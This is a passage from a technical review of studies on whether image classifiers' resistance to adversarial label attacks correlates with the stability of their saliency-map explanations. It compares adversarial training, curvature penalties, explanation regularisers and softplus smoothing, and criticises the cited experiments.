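With the Hessian penalty, the network's maps and labels both became much steadier under random perturbation, but both were still fragile in the worst case. Its ln P for an inconsistent map fell from −18.63, about 1 in 120 million, to −99.20, which means that the simulation stopped without finding such a map for nearly every image. In the worst case, however, the maps had a correlation of only 0.08, and J stayed positive at 8.99, so the search could still change the label of a typical image. Comparing ln P for the maps with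 worst-case J for the labels would wrongly suggest that the network combines robust explanations with fragile labels. The results do separate two meanings of explanation robustness, because inconsistent maps can be extremely rare among random perturbations and still turn up in a deliberate search.

The gradient penalty results are harder to reconcile with a strong correlation. On CIFAR-10, the penalty made random label changes about 70 times more common and random map inconsistencies about 23 times rarer. The effects were reversed in the worst case, where J improved slightly and map correlation worsened slightly, though these differences are small enough to be noise. On CelebA, the penalty halved J, from 51.08 to 25.29, while the worst-case map correlation fell from 0.08 to 0.06.

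Huang and colleagues conclude that the Hessian penalty is more effective than the gradient penalty for both kinds of robustness, as their bounds suggest. But the CIFAR-10 comparison may not be fair. The Hessian penalty lowered clean accuracy by about 10 points and the gradient penalty by 0.2 points, which suggests that they applied the gradient penalty much more weakly.

Huang and colleagues describe a correlation but do not calculate one across networks. If we rank the five networks by J and by worst-case map correlation, Spearman's rank correlation is 1.0 on MNIST, 0.8 on CIFAR-10 and about 0.67 on CelebA. These values are high, but five networks are very few. Of the 120 ways to order five networks, 8 give a coefficient of 0.8 or more, so chance alone would produce a result at least as high as CIFAR-10's one time in 15. Testing more images would make each network's average more precise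 but would not add networks. The CelebA result also depends heavily on the adversarially trained network. The other four have values of J from 18.71 to 51.08, but their map correlations all lie between 0.06 and 0.09.

Differences of that size can arise without any change in training method. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues compared four architectures, presumably all ordinarily trained. With Gradient × Input as the explanation, the worst-case map correlation was 0.017 for ResNet20 and 0.077 for VGG16. Changing the architecture therefore had about the same effect as adding the Hessian penalty, and only adversarial training had a clearly larger one. The explanation method also matters, and Huang and colleagues do not say which one they used to compare the training schemes.

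They also searched for perturbations that change the label while keeping the map as similar as possible. On CIFAR-10, the Pearson correlation between the old and new maps was 0.85 for the ordinary network and 0.80 after adversarial training, so the map often stayed similar when the label changed. This is consistent with the proof by Boopathy and colleagues that changing the label must change the map, because they measure absolute changes, which can be large even when the correlation is high.

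### Stability relative to the output

More recently, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) confirmed in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* that adversarial training makes saliency maps more stable against noise, but found that it can make them less stable by another measure. They trained three networks on each of three datasets: Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10, and ImageNette (a ten-class subset of ImageNet). One network had ordinary training, one had adversarial training, and the third had adversarial training plus a smoothing step inside the network. They measured the maps on 1,000 test images that all three networks labelled correctly.

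To measure input-side stability, they added Gaussian noise to an image, kept only noisy versions with the same label, and compared the explanation maps of the original and noisy images by structural similarity, an index that is higher when two pictures share the same local patterns. The ordinary network was the least stable on every dataset, and its maps deteriorated quickly as the noise grew. Adversarial training improved stability on all three datasets. This agrees with Huang and colleagues' result for random perturbations, but the test did not involve an attacker.

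Output-side stability relates the change in the map to the change in the network's scores. For an image x with map I(x) and scores z(x) before the softmax, Bhusal and colleagues compute the relative output stability,

ROS = max ‖(I(x) − I(x′)) / I(x)‖ / max(‖z(x) − z(x′)‖, ε_min)

where the outer maximum is over nearby images x′ with the same label, the division by I(x) is pixel by pixel, and ε_min is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Despite the name, a high value means low stability: the map changes a lot for a given change in the scores.

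The table gives their results for the plain gradient map. Sparsity is the Gini index, which is 0 if every pixel has the same importance and 1 if a single pixel has all of it.

| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | Sparsity | ROS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Ordinary | 89.9% | 9.5% | 0.54 | 11.03 |
| | Adversarial | 79.9% | 67.7% | 0.74 | 13.12 |
| | Adversarial, smoothed | 80.3% | 66.8% | 0.73 | 11.77 |
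| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.9% | 4.8% | 0.49 | 2.33 |
| | Adversarial | 80.5% | 54.3% | 0.68 | 2.55 |
| | Adversarial, smoothed | 80.8% | 53.9% | 0.67 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette | Ordinary | 96.3% | 1.6% | 0.51 | 2.74 |
| | Adversarial | 70.8% | 12.2% | 0.53 | 2.88 |
| | Adversarial, smoothed | 66.6% | 13.5% | 0.54 | 2.77 |

Adversarial training raised ROS by 19 per cent on Fashion-MNIST, 9 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 5 per cent on ImageNette. ROS also rose for Integrated Gradients maps, although by under 1 per cent on ImageNette. Bhusal and colleagues do not report how much the results varied across repeated training runs, so the smaller differences may not be reliable.

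They interpret the rise as a trade-off in which maps become sparser but may fluctuate even when the scores hardly change. The ratio could also rise because adversarial training makes a network's output steadier, which shrinks the denominator. Suppose that a perturbation changes an ordinary network's map by 4 in relative terms and its scores by 2, but an adversarially trained network's map by 3 and its scores by 1. The ratio rises from 2 to 3 even though the map has become steadier.

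Sparsity can also inflate the numerator. The formula divides each pixel's change by that pixel's original importance, so a change from 0.001 to 0.002 counts as much as one from 0.5 to 1, and a sparse map has many pixels near zero. ROS can therefore rise after adversarial training even if explanations become more stable, and the structural similarity results suggest that they do.

The smoothing step follows the network's first convolutional or residual block. A Gaussian filter blurs each channel of the feature map over a three-by-three neighbourhood, a learned layer mixes the blurred channels, and the network adds the result to the original feature map. This is meant to suppress fine fluctuations that would otherwise carry through to the gradient. Smoothing improved input-side stability beyond what adversarial training alone achieved, most clearly on ImageNette and at higher noise levels.

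This comparison is more informative about correlation because the two adversarially trained networks hardly differ in clean accuracy, adversarial accuracy or sparsity on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Input-side stability still improved, so a change to the architecture can make the explanation maps more stable without making classification more robust.

Smoothing has a less consistent effect on ROS. For the plain gradient, it removed about two thirds of the deterioration on Fashion-MNIST and most of it on ImageNette, but almost none on CIFAR-10. For Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10, Bhusal and colleagues give the smoothed network's ROS as 4.36 in one table and 4.16 in another. The ordinary network's ROS is 4.25, so it is unclear whether the smoothed network's maps were more or less stable than the ordinary network's. The choice of filter also matters. On Fashion-MNIST, mean and median filters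 made ROS for Integrated Gradients worse than it was with adversarial training alone.

Bhusal and colleagues also asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to judge the maps. The students saw all three maps side by side, and 58 per cent found the smoothed network's map the easiest to understand, while 27 per cent chose the one from plain adversarial training and 15 per cent chose the ordinary network's. On a five-point scale for trust, the ordinary network's maps averaged 2.02 and the two adversarially trained networks' maps averaged 3.08 and 3.14. These ratings reflect how the maps look on unperturbed images, and a convincing map may still be easy to change.

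### Why adversarial training makes maps sparse

Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, argue that sparsity is a by-product of the particular attack a network trained against, rather than of robustness in general. When an attacker may change every input value by up to ε, a linear score can move by at most ε times the l1 norm of its gradient. Training against such an attacker therefore works like a penalty on that norm.

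An l1 penalty favours sparse gradients. The gradients (3, 4) and (5, 0) have the same Euclidean length, 5, but their l1 norms are 7 and 5. An attacker who can change each pixel separately by up to ε does less damage to a network with the gradient (5, 0). If the attacker is instead limited to perturbations of Euclidean length ε, the damage is 5ε for both gradients, so training does not favour the sparse one.

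Lunk and colleagues turn this into a theorem for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and two classes. Their training objective has three parts: the ordinary loss, a penalty on how far an attacker within the budget can push the score towards the wrong class, and weight decay, which penalises large weights. They let the amount of data and the width of the network grow while the budget and the weight decay shrink at matching rates. Under some conditions on the data and the loss, a subsequence of the trained networks then converges to a classifier f that has the lowest achievable expected loss and, among all such classifiers, minimises

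∫ ‖∇f(x)‖₁ μ(x) dx + α[f].

Here μ is the density of the data, so the integral is the average l1 norm of the gradient. The term [f] measures the function's complexity. It is the smallest weight-decay penalty with which an infinitely wide network could represent the function. α is the limiting ratio of weight decay to budget. When several classifiers are equally accurate, training yields one that balances a small l1 gradient norm against low complexity.

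The theorem does not cover the networks in the experiments above, because it concerns shallow networks and vanishing budgets. Its objective is also identical to standard adversarial training only for particular losses. Lunk and colleagues therefore trained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 with different budgets, five times each, and examined existing ResNet50 networks for ImageNet. Larger training budgets led to a smaller l1 norm and sparser gradients on both datasets. With small budgets, the networks were about as accurate on clean images as ordinary ones, but their gradients were noticeably sparser. Most gradient entries were very small, but very few were exactly zero.

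A network can have many small gradient entries because its whole gradient is small. To rule this out, Lunk and colleagues used the Hoyer index, which depends on the ratio of the l1 norm to the Euclidean length and so does not change when all entries shrink by the same factor. For one-hidden-layer networks that distinguished frogs from ships, the index was about 0.12 after ordinary training, 0.20 after adversarial training and 0.22 after training with their own objective.

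The most informative experiment replaced the per-pixel perturbation budget with a Euclidean one. Adversarial training still changed the accuracy under attack and the l1 norm of the gradient, but the Hoyer index fell slightly as the budget grew instead of rising. Weight decay alone gave no robustness and hardly changed the index. The sparse maps seem to come from training against per-pixel attacks, and a network can become harder to attack without developing them.

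### Several changes at once

An adversarially trained network differs from an ordinary one in classification robustness, clean accuracy, gradient size, sparsity and curvature. With only two networks, all the properties that differ are perfectly correlated, so a steadier explanation map could be due to any of them.

Lost accuracy cannot explain the improvement that Huang and colleagues found on MNIST, because clean accuracy was 99.1 per cent after ordinary training and 98.9 per cent after adversarial training. A smaller gradient cannot explain it either, because the Pearson correlation ignores scale. Squared distance does depend on scale, so if every entry of the gradient maps shrinks to a tenth, the squared distances between them shrink to a hundredth. Sparsity also affects the distance between the maps of two different images, which Chen and colleagues use in their explanation loss.

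Curvature is still the best candidate for a shared cause, since the Hessian penalty improved both kinds of robustness on all three datasets. But the penalty also lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10, and Huang and colleagues do not report the curvature of the networks they trained. Even in the series of TRADES networks that Chen and colleagues compare, accuracy and gradient size can change along with robustness.

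## Training for steady explanations, then testing the classifier

If the robustness of labels and explanations is positively correlated, training a network to keep its saliency maps steady should also make its labels harder to change. Several studies tried this in 2019 and 2020, and their largely positive results are one source of the belief that the two are correlated. But most of the methods search during training for the worst perturbation of each image, as adversarial training does, so a gain in adversarial accuracy could come from the search rather than from the steadier maps.

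### Adversarial training as a special case

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, a different group from Chen, Huang and colleagues, built a training penalty from Integrated Gradients. Here the method starts from the clean image x rather than a black one, ends at a perturbed image x′, and explains the change in the classification loss ℓ between the two. Each pixel's entry is its share of that change. Training minimises the average of

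ℓ(x) + λ max s(IG(x, x′))

where the maximum is over all x′ within the budget, λ is a weight, and s measures the size of the attribution.

Suppose s adds up the entries. By completeness, the total is ℓ(x′) − ℓ(x). With λ = 1, the objective becomes ℓ(x) + max [ℓ(x′) − ℓ(x)], which equals max ℓ(x′), the adversarial training objective of Madry and colleagues. Ordinary adversarial training is therefore a special case of this objective, and Chen, Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that adversarial training gives some control over explanations. They add that the control can be weak, because entries of opposite sign cancel. If one pixel contributes +0.9 to the change in loss and another −0.8, the sum is only 0.1.

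Their own methods use the l1 norm, which gives 1.7 in that example. IG-NORM sets s to the l1 norm. IG-SUM-NORM sets s to the sum plus β times the norm, so it maximises ℓ(x′) + β‖IG(x, x′)‖₁, which is adversarial training with an explanation penalty. IG-NORM also trains for robust labels, though indirectly, because the norm is never smaller than the sum and so its objective with λ = 1 is an upper bound on the adversarial loss.

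Chen, Wu and colleagues prove that the sum and the norm give the same objective for single-layer networks with common losses and a limit on how much each pixel can change. The worst perturbation moves every pixel in the direction that raises the loss, so no terms in the sum cancel. They conclude that robust interpretation and robust prediction coincide for these models. The proof does not extend to deep networks.

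They attacked the labels with PGD and the explanation maps with the method of Ghorbani and colleagues. Each cell in the table gives adversarial accuracy first, then the overlap between the most important pixels before and after the explanation attack. The overlap is calculated on the top 1,000 pixels for Flower, a set of flower photographs, and on the top 100 for the other datasets, including GTSRB, a set of traffic sign photographs.

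| Dataset | Ordinary | Adversarial | IG-NORM | IG-SUM-NORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.00% / 46.61% | 92.47% / 62.56% | 81.43% / 71.36% | 88.17% / 72.45% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.01% / 39.01% | 73.01% / 46.12% | 65.95% / 59.22% | 70.26% / 72.08% |
| GTSRB | 21.05% / 54.16% | 83.24% / 68.85% | 75.24% / 74.81% | 77.12% / 74.04% |
| Flower | 0.00% / 8.12% | 41.91% / 55.87% | 24.26% / 64.68% | 47.06% / 66.33% |

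All three robust methods improve on ordinary training in both adversarial accuracy and the steadiness of the explanation maps, which fits a positive correlation. Among the three, the pattern is closer to a trade-off. Adversarial training has the highest adversarial accuracy and the least steady maps on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and GTSRB. IG-SUM-NORM is best on both measures only on Flower. The Flower accuracies are all multiples of 1/136, so the test set probably had 136 images, and the five-point gain would then be seven images.

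IG-NORM's labels may also seem robust only because the attack was weak. Boopathy and colleagues retested it on MNIST with a budget of 0.3. Its accuracy was 90.5 per cent against 10-step PGD but 0.5 per cent against 100-step PGD. IG-SUM-NORM's accuracy fell only from 94.0 to 88.0 per cent. The retest used a different network and a coarser approximation of the integral, so it is not an exact replication. Still, the contrast suggests that the adversarial loss in IG-SUM-NORM, rather than the explanation penalty, protects the labels.

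Poor optimisation could also explain IG-NORM's failure. When training on MNIST stopped, the classification loss was about 1 but the explanation penalty was still between 10 and 20. Chen, Wu and colleagues suggest that the second derivatives needed for the penalty may be numerically unstable in deep networks.

Later work along the same lines made explanation maps much steadier without a matching gain in adversarial accuracy. Sarkar, Sarkar and Balasubramanian (2020), in *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness*, introduced two explanation terms. One concentrates the true class's map on a few pixels and spreads the strongest rival class's map evenly over the image. The other penalises changes in the map, especially at important pixels. Top-pixel overlap rose to 81.00 per cent on MNIST and 81.50 per cent on Fashion-MNIST, but adversarial accuracy stayed below that of adversarial training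 on every dataset except Flower.

Sarkar and colleagues also removed each explanation term in turn while keeping the same worst-case search, which raises the classification loss and the change in attribution together. On the three datasets they tested, removing a term lowered the overlap by 1.1 to 4.4 points and adversarial accuracy by 0.3 to 2.2 points, so the explanation terms affected the maps somewhat more than the labels. The researchers did not report a run with both terms removed. *FAR* (2020), a more general framework, has the same confound because its objective is still adversarial training when the explanation term has zero weight.

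In Sarkar and colleagues' results, two methods had similar explanation robustness but very different classification robustness. With a larger network on Flower, adversarial training and a method by Singh and colleagues, which trains the map to resemble the image itself, produced almost equally steady maps, with overlaps of 80.84 and 79.84 per cent. Their adversarial accuracies were 69.85 and 33.08 per cent. Sarkar and colleagues had no access to the code for Singh and colleagues' method and took its figures from the original publication, so small differences in the attack could account for part of the gap.

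### A penalty on the maps of several classes

Boopathy and colleagues developed their training method from their proof that a changed label forces a change in complete maps. Its loss is

L(x, y) + γ D̃(x, x′)

D̃(x, x′) = ½ ‖I(x, y) − I(x′, y)‖₁ + ½ Σ pᵢ(x′) ‖I(x, i) − I(x′, i)‖₁

where the sum runs over every class i except the true class y. L is the ordinary classification loss on the clean image, and the weight γ is 0.01. The first half of D̃ measures how far the true class's map moves. The second half measures how far the other maps move. The defender does not know which wrong label an attacker will aim for, so each map counts in proportion to pᵢ(x′), the probability that the network gives that class on the perturbed image. The maps come from CAM, which is complete and cheap to compute.

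The first version, Int, searches for the perturbation that maximises D̃. The second, Int2, searches for the one that maximises the classification loss, as adversarial training does, and then penalises how much the maps move at that point. Neither version includes the classification loss on perturbed images in its training objective.

The table compares both with adversarial training. Restricted ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet with broader classes. Map correlation is Kendall's rank correlation between the true class's map before and after an explanation attack. It is 1 if the order of importance does not change. Each figure comes from 200 test images, and the attacks on labels and maps both use 200 steps.

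| Dataset and attack budget | Adversarial accuracy: adversarial training / Int / Int2 | Map correlation: adversarial training / Int / Int2 |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 94.0% / 90.5% / 93.5% | 0.955 / 0.968 / 0.967 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 89.0% / 79.0% / 84.5% | 0.857 / 0.913 / 0.918 |
| MNIST, 0.35 | 1.0% / 18.0% / 55.5% | 0.467 / 0.504 / 0.612 |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 0.0% / 14.0% / 38.5% | 0.136 / 0.320 / 0.351 |
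| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 60.5% / 63.0% / 59.5% | 0.912 / 0.859 / 0.868 |
| CIFAR-10, 4/255 | 48.5% / 48.5% / 46.5% | 0.816 / 0.763 / 0.779 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 17.0% / 27.0% / 29.0% | 0.629 / 0.682 / 0.674 |
| Restricted ImageNet, 2/255 | 45.5% / 57.0% / 54.5% | 0.975 / 0.988 / 0.989 |
| Restricted ImageNet, 8/255 | 7.0% / 28.0% / 26.5% | 0.884 / 0.946 / 0.952 |

On MNIST, adversarial training protects labels better up to the training budget of 0.3, and the explanation methods protect them better beyond it. On CIFAR-10, the methods are about equal at small budgets, but Int and Int2 do better at the training budget of 8/255. On Restricted ImageNet, Int and Int2 do better at every budget tested. However, adversarial training keeps the explanation maps steadier on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 4/255, even though it doesn't penalise changes in them.

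The Restricted ImageNet comparison favours the explanation methods. Training used a perturbation budget of 0.003 for every network, which is less than one brightness level, and the smallest attack was 2.6 times as large. Int also had a clean accuracy of 66 per cent, compared with 79 per cent for adversarial training. With a larger training budget, adversarial training might also have traded clean accuracy for robustness.

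The CIFAR-10 baseline also looks weak. The adversarially trained network kept 17.0 per cent of its labels at 8/255, but a smaller convolutional network that Boopathy and colleagues trained in the same way kept 28.5 per cent. When the smaller network was trained with Int2 instead, it kept 26.0 per cent. With Int it kept about 22 or 23 per cent, depending on which of two conflicting sets of row labels is correct. Int2 therefore gave the smaller network steadier maps than adversarial training did, with a correlation of 0.875 against 0.783, but not more robust labels.

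A control on MNIST shows that the worst-case search alone does not explain the gain. Boopathy and colleagues trained a version that penalised only the true class's map. At a budget of 0.3, it kept 12.5 per cent of its labels, compared with 79.0 per cent for Int. Its maps had a correlation of 0.692, far above the −0.085 of an ordinary network, so a network can have fairly steady maps and still lose most of its labels.

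As in the proof, the other classes matter because penalising only the true class's map still allows their scores to rise. Because the maps are complete, the successful penalty also penalises changes in the class scores. Its success therefore doesn't show that steadier gradient maps, which are not complete, would also protect the label.

Boopathy and colleagues tested classification robustness more rigorously than most work in this area. They checked for obfuscated gradients, which occur when a defence misleads gradient-based attacks without removing the weakness. Int's accuracy on MNIST fell from 91.0 to 79.0 per cent as the attack increased from 10 to 100 steps, and stayed there at 200. But both Int and Int2 use a worst-case search, so their results do not show what the same penalty would achieve without one.

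### Copying the maps of a robust network

Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, trained networks without such a search. They asked whether a network with interpretable gradients would resist attacks on its labels. Their loss is

L(x, y) − λ_d cos(J(x), T(x)) + λ_m ‖J(x)‖

Here J(x) is the gradient map for the correct class and T(x) is a target map. The cosine term pushes the two maps to point in the same direction, and the last term keeps the gradient small.

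The target maps came from a second network, usually an adversarially trained one. Noack and colleagues produced them with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of an image, and then set the less important values to zero. They compared these targets with maps from an ordinary network and with robust maps whose pixels they had randomly shuffled. Another baseline used no target but penalised the size of the gradients for every class. The CIFAR-10 results below come from PGD with 40 steps.

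| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at 4/255 | Accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.00% | 0.74% | 0.01% |
| Gradient-size penalty | 85.41% | 32.27% | 2.51% |
| Targets from an ordinary network | 84.39% | 28.00% | 1.84% |
| Shuffled robust targets | 85.70% | 29.19% | 1.87% |
| Robust targets | 85.69% | 46.64% | 14.25% |
| Adversarial training, source of the robust targets | 90.34% | 59.43% | 25.37% |

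Matching the robust maps gave a little over half the robustness that adversarial training achieved at 8/255. A smaller gradient cannot explain all of this gain, because shuffled targets and the gradient-size penalty did much worse. On MNIST, Noack and colleagues found that adversarial accuracy fell as they shuffled more of the target pixels, even though the gradient also became smaller.

The results depended heavily on which network supplied the target maps. On CIFAR-10, maps from an ordinary network did no better than shuffled ones, so the benefit may come from information that adversarial training had already put into the robust maps. The method would then still rely indirectly on worst-case search, through the network that supplied the targets.

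Noack and colleagues argue that their method does more than copy a robust network. In one MNIST test, with a per-pixel budget of 0.25, the network trained with their method had 41.22 per cent accuracy under attack, compared with 32.07 per cent for the network that supplied its maps. However, the source network had been trained against Euclidean perturbations, not the per-pixel perturbations used in this test. Another network, trained with a larger Euclidean budget, reached 49.98 per cent. The reported accuracies are averages over three random restarts of the attack. A stricter test would count an image as robust only if the network classified it correctly in all three.

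Noack and colleagues examined how maps look on clean images and did not attack the maps. Their results therefore support a link between robust labels and interpretable gradients but provide little evidence about explanation robustness.

### Steady maps and well-placed maps

A map can stay fixed on the grass behind a dog under every perturbation, which makes it steady but badly placed. Another can highlight the dog in the original photograph and move to the grass under attack. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, train for both properties with separate terms. Their method, EGAT, minimises

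L_cls + 0.5 L_adv + L_egl + L_reg

- L_cls is the ordinary classification loss.
- L_adv compares the clean image with a PGD-perturbed copy. It penalises the difference between the two predictions, as TRADES does, plus 0.2 times the distance between the two saliency maps.
- L_egl penalises disagreement between the saliency map and a guide that marks where the network should look.
- L_reg blends pairs of images from the same class, and asks for the correct label and a correspondingly blended map. It also favours maps with few large values.

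The maps come from Grad-CAM, a method related to CAM that uses gradients to weight a network's internal feature maps. The guide is normally a greyscale copy of the image rather than a human annotation, so training with it rewards attention to bright pixels whether or not they belong to the object. Sarkar and colleagues had made much the same objection to Singh and colleagues' method, which can fail when the object is dark or the background contains bright areas.

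Chen, Chen and colleagues tried human-labelled guides, and accuracy improved on photographs from unfamiliar collections, rising from 46.59 to 56.80 per cent on VOC2007. These images were not attacked, so the result suggests that well-placed maps help a network generalise, but it doesn't show whether they make its labels harder to attack.

The main experiments used ResNet-50 networks on eight datasets. Four come from VLCS, a benchmark that combines collections of everyday photographs, and four from Terra Incognita, which contains wildlife pictures from different camera locations. EGAT had the highest adversarial accuracy on all eight under PGD attacks with a perturbation limit of 0.02, about 5/255. On LabelMe, one of the photograph collections, its accuracy was 55.66 per cent, compared with 7.31 per cent for the best competing method.

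The size of that lead is misleading because EGAT was compared with IG-NORM and several methods for handling unfamiliar data, but not with standard PGD adversarial training or TRADES. The main attack also had only ten steps, the number at which IG-NORM had looked robust on MNIST. Chen, Chen and colleagues tried three other attacks and larger budgets. EGAT usually stayed ahead, but its accuracy on Terra Incognita fell to between 10 and 20 per cent under PGD at high budgets.

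Two scores measure explanation quality. Comprehensiveness is how much the predicted probability drops when the highlighted region is removed (higher is better), and sufficiency is how much it drops when only that region remains (lower is better). EGAT had the best comprehensiveness on five of the eight datasets, but its sufficiency was worse than that of ordinary training on seven. These scores show whether the network relies on the highlighted region. They do not measure agreement with annotated regions or steadiness under attack, for which the evidence is a set of heatmaps for three photographs.

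Chen, Chen and colleagues also argue theoretically that EGAT's predictions should be more stable. They use a bound of the same form as Huang and colleagues' bound on the loss, with a gradient term and a curvature term. They treat the saliency map as the gradient with respect to the pixels, although the training penalty acts on Grad-CAM, and they assume that training lowers both terms.

Removing parts of EGAT shows more directly where its label robustness comes from. Without the guide, average adversarial accuracy over the eight datasets was 58.1 per cent, slightly above the full method's 56.5 per cent. On LabelMe, removing the guide did not change adversarial accuracy, but removing L_adv reduced it to 11.32 per cent. Training maps to match the guide was therefore not the main source of the gain. On one Terra Incognita location, the version without L_adv still reached 36.22 per cent, against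 9.82 per cent for ordinary training, so the guide or the blended images can help in some cases.

The effect of steady explanations is harder to isolate because L_adv penalises both changed predictions and changed maps, and the experiment removes both penalties together. The version without the guide keeps both. A direct test would vary only the map penalty and use no worst-case search, as SEP does by penalising changes in the map under random noise.

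## Lowering curvature and measuring the explanations

If a flat input landscape protects explanations, lowering a network's curvature should make its saliency maps steadier. Dombrowski and colleagues first tested this in 2019 by smoothing only the copy of the network that computes the map. Later studies trained the classifier itself to be smoother. The maps usually became steadier, but none of these studies measured adversarial accuracy.

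### Smoothing only the explanation

A lower β makes each softplus neuron bend more gradually. The neuron's slope rises from 0.1 to 0.9 over an input range of 0.044 when β = 100, and over a range of 4.4 when β = 1. The maximum second derivative of softplus is β/4, so lowering β from 100 to 1 reduces it from 25 to 0.25. When each neuron bends less sharply, the network's gradient tends to turn more slowly as the image changes.

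Dombrowski and colleagues took images they had manipulated to give false maps and recomputed the maps with softplus in place of ReLU, gradually lowering softplus's β parameter. As β fell, the maps moved away from the attacker's target and back towards the originals. A β of about 1 worked well.

An attacker who knows about the smoothing can attack the smoothed map directly, so they also ran 100 targeted attacks on maps computed with β = 0.8. They measured how close each manipulated map came to its target by mean squared error, structural similarity and Pearson correlation. On all three measures and for all six explanation methods, these attacks generally came less close than attacks on unsmoothed maps, even though their perturbations were about as visible or more so. They show the results only as plots, so the size of the gain is hard to state.

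The comparison may also overstate the benefit of smoothing. For most explanation methods, the attack ran for 1,500 steps on the unsmoothed map but only 500 on the smoothed map. A smoother objective may need fewer steps, but a longer attack might have brought the smoothed map closer to the target. Distance from the target also does not measure how far a map has moved from its original, and neither does the final explanation loss of Chen and colleagues.

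SmoothGrad gave similar protection. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that SmoothGrad and softplus are equivalent for a single ReLU neuron with a particular noise distribution. The neuron's gradient is its weight vector when it is active and zero otherwise. Averaging over noise therefore gives the weight vector times the share of noisy copies that activate the neuron, and that share rises smoothly, as the slope of softplus does. Softplus takes less computation because it needs one forward and one backward pass, while SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50 of each.

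The objection that such a map explains only the smoothed copy can be serious. Mehrpanah and colleagues trained a ResNet50 with ReLU on ImageNette and then switched it to softplus with β = 1. Its accuracy fell from 77 to 10 per cent, which is chance level for ten classes, and its gradient maps became almost perfectly steady. A steady map from such a copy reveals little about the original classifier. The copies in the 2019 study may have behaved better, since lowering β brought back maps that resembled the originals.

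### Smoothing the classifier during training

Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, avoided this objection by training smoother classifiers and explaining those same classifiers. They start from a bound on the Hessian of the class score. For a fully connected softplus network with L layers and weight matrices W₁ to W_L, the Frobenius norm of the Hessian satisfies

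‖H‖ ≤ (β/4) Σₘ ( ‖W₁‖² ⋯ ‖Wₘ‖² · ‖Wₘ₊₁‖ ⋯ ‖W_L‖ )

where m runs from 1 to L. Each term gives the contribution of the bends in one layer. A second derivative measures how changing one pixel alters the effect of changing another. Both changes must pass through the layers up to m before they interact there, so those weights count twice. The result then passes once through the remaining layers.

With three layers that each have norm 2, the sum is 16 + 32 + 64 = 112. Halving the norms reduces it to 3. The bound therefore suggests lowering curvature by shrinking the weights with weight decay or by using a smaller β. Unlike the 2019 theorem, the resulting limit on the map holds even when the attacker changes the score.

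A smaller β does not by itself limit what a network can compute. Multiplying a β = 10 network's first-layer weights by a factor, dividing its last-layer weights by the same factor and adjusting its biases to match can give a β = 1 network that computes exactly the same function. But training did not produce this solution. When β was lowered from 10 to 1 without weight decay, the average weight norm fell from 30.01 to 27.76 and the average Hessian norm fell from 503.61 to 59.21.

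The third method adds the squared Hessian norm to the training loss. Computing it exactly would take one backward pass per input value, or 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. Dombrowski and colleagues instead multiply the Hessian by a random Gaussian vector and take the squared length of the result, which on average equals the squared norm. A single random vector gave an estimate within about 6 per cent of the true norm. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) uses the exact calculation as one of its baselines.

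They trained 120 small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with this penalty, and others without it. To test the maps, they added Gaussian noise to all 10,000 test images and computed the Pearson correlation between the gradient maps before and after. They call the noisy images adversarial, but they did not search for a damaging perturbation. The table gives results for noise with a standard deviation of 2.5 per cent of the input range. Every network except the first has the same moderate weight decay.

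| Network | Clean accuracy | Hessian norm | Map correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no weight decay | 85.75% | not reported | 0.32 |
| ReLU | 88.63% | not reported | 0.45 |
| Softplus, β = 10 | 88.84% | 91.68 | 0.49 |
| Softplus, β = 1 | 86.80% | 28.45 | 0.63 |
| Softplus, β = 10, Hessian penalty 10⁻⁶ | 88.24% | 17.68 | 0.73 |
| Softplus, β = 10, Hessian penalty 10⁻⁴ | 86.54% | 3.08 | 0.88 |
| Softplus, β = 10, Hessian penalty 10⁻² | 82.72% | 0.41 | 0.90 |

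Networks with lower curvature had steadier maps. The network with a penalty of 10⁻⁶ was about 2.5 points more accurate than the plain ReLU network, and its map correlation was more than twice as high. Stronger penalties brought smaller gains and reduced accuracy. Very strong weight decay similarly reduced a ReLU network's accuracy, to 81.41 per cent.

The Hessian norm does not predict the correlation well when different methods are used to lower it. With β = 10 and strong weight decay, one network had a Hessian norm of 9.54 and a correlation of 0.64. Another, trained with a Hessian penalty and no weight decay, had a norm of 8.49 and a correlation of 0.84. Both were about 86 per cent accurate. The correlations probably differ because weight decay shrinks the gradient along with the Hessian, while Pearson correlation depends on how much the gradient changes relative to its own length, not on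 the map's scale.

The gains extended to other explanation methods. With weight decay, β = 10 and a penalty of 10⁻⁶, the correlation rose from 0.44 to 0.76 for Gradient × Input, from 0.53 to 0.82 for Integrated Gradients and from 0.78 to 0.94 for Guided Backpropagation. It rose from 0.91 to 0.98 for Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, which passes the class score back to the pixels using a separate rule at each layer. High values for the last two methods are not necessarily good, because a map that doesn't depend on the network can easily be stable. Dombrowski and colleagues cite earlier work showing that some attractive maps hardly change when researchers randomise the network's weights.

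Softplus and the Hessian penalty helped less against salt-and-pepper noise, which turns a few pixels fully black or white, than against other kinds of noise. One would expect this if the methods mainly flatten the landscape close to each image, since changing a pixel that much is a large step in one direction.

Even a correlation of 0.88 under Gaussian noise does not show that a deliberate attack would fail, as the Hessian-penalised network of Huang and colleagues illustrates.

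### Steadier maps from a larger learning rate

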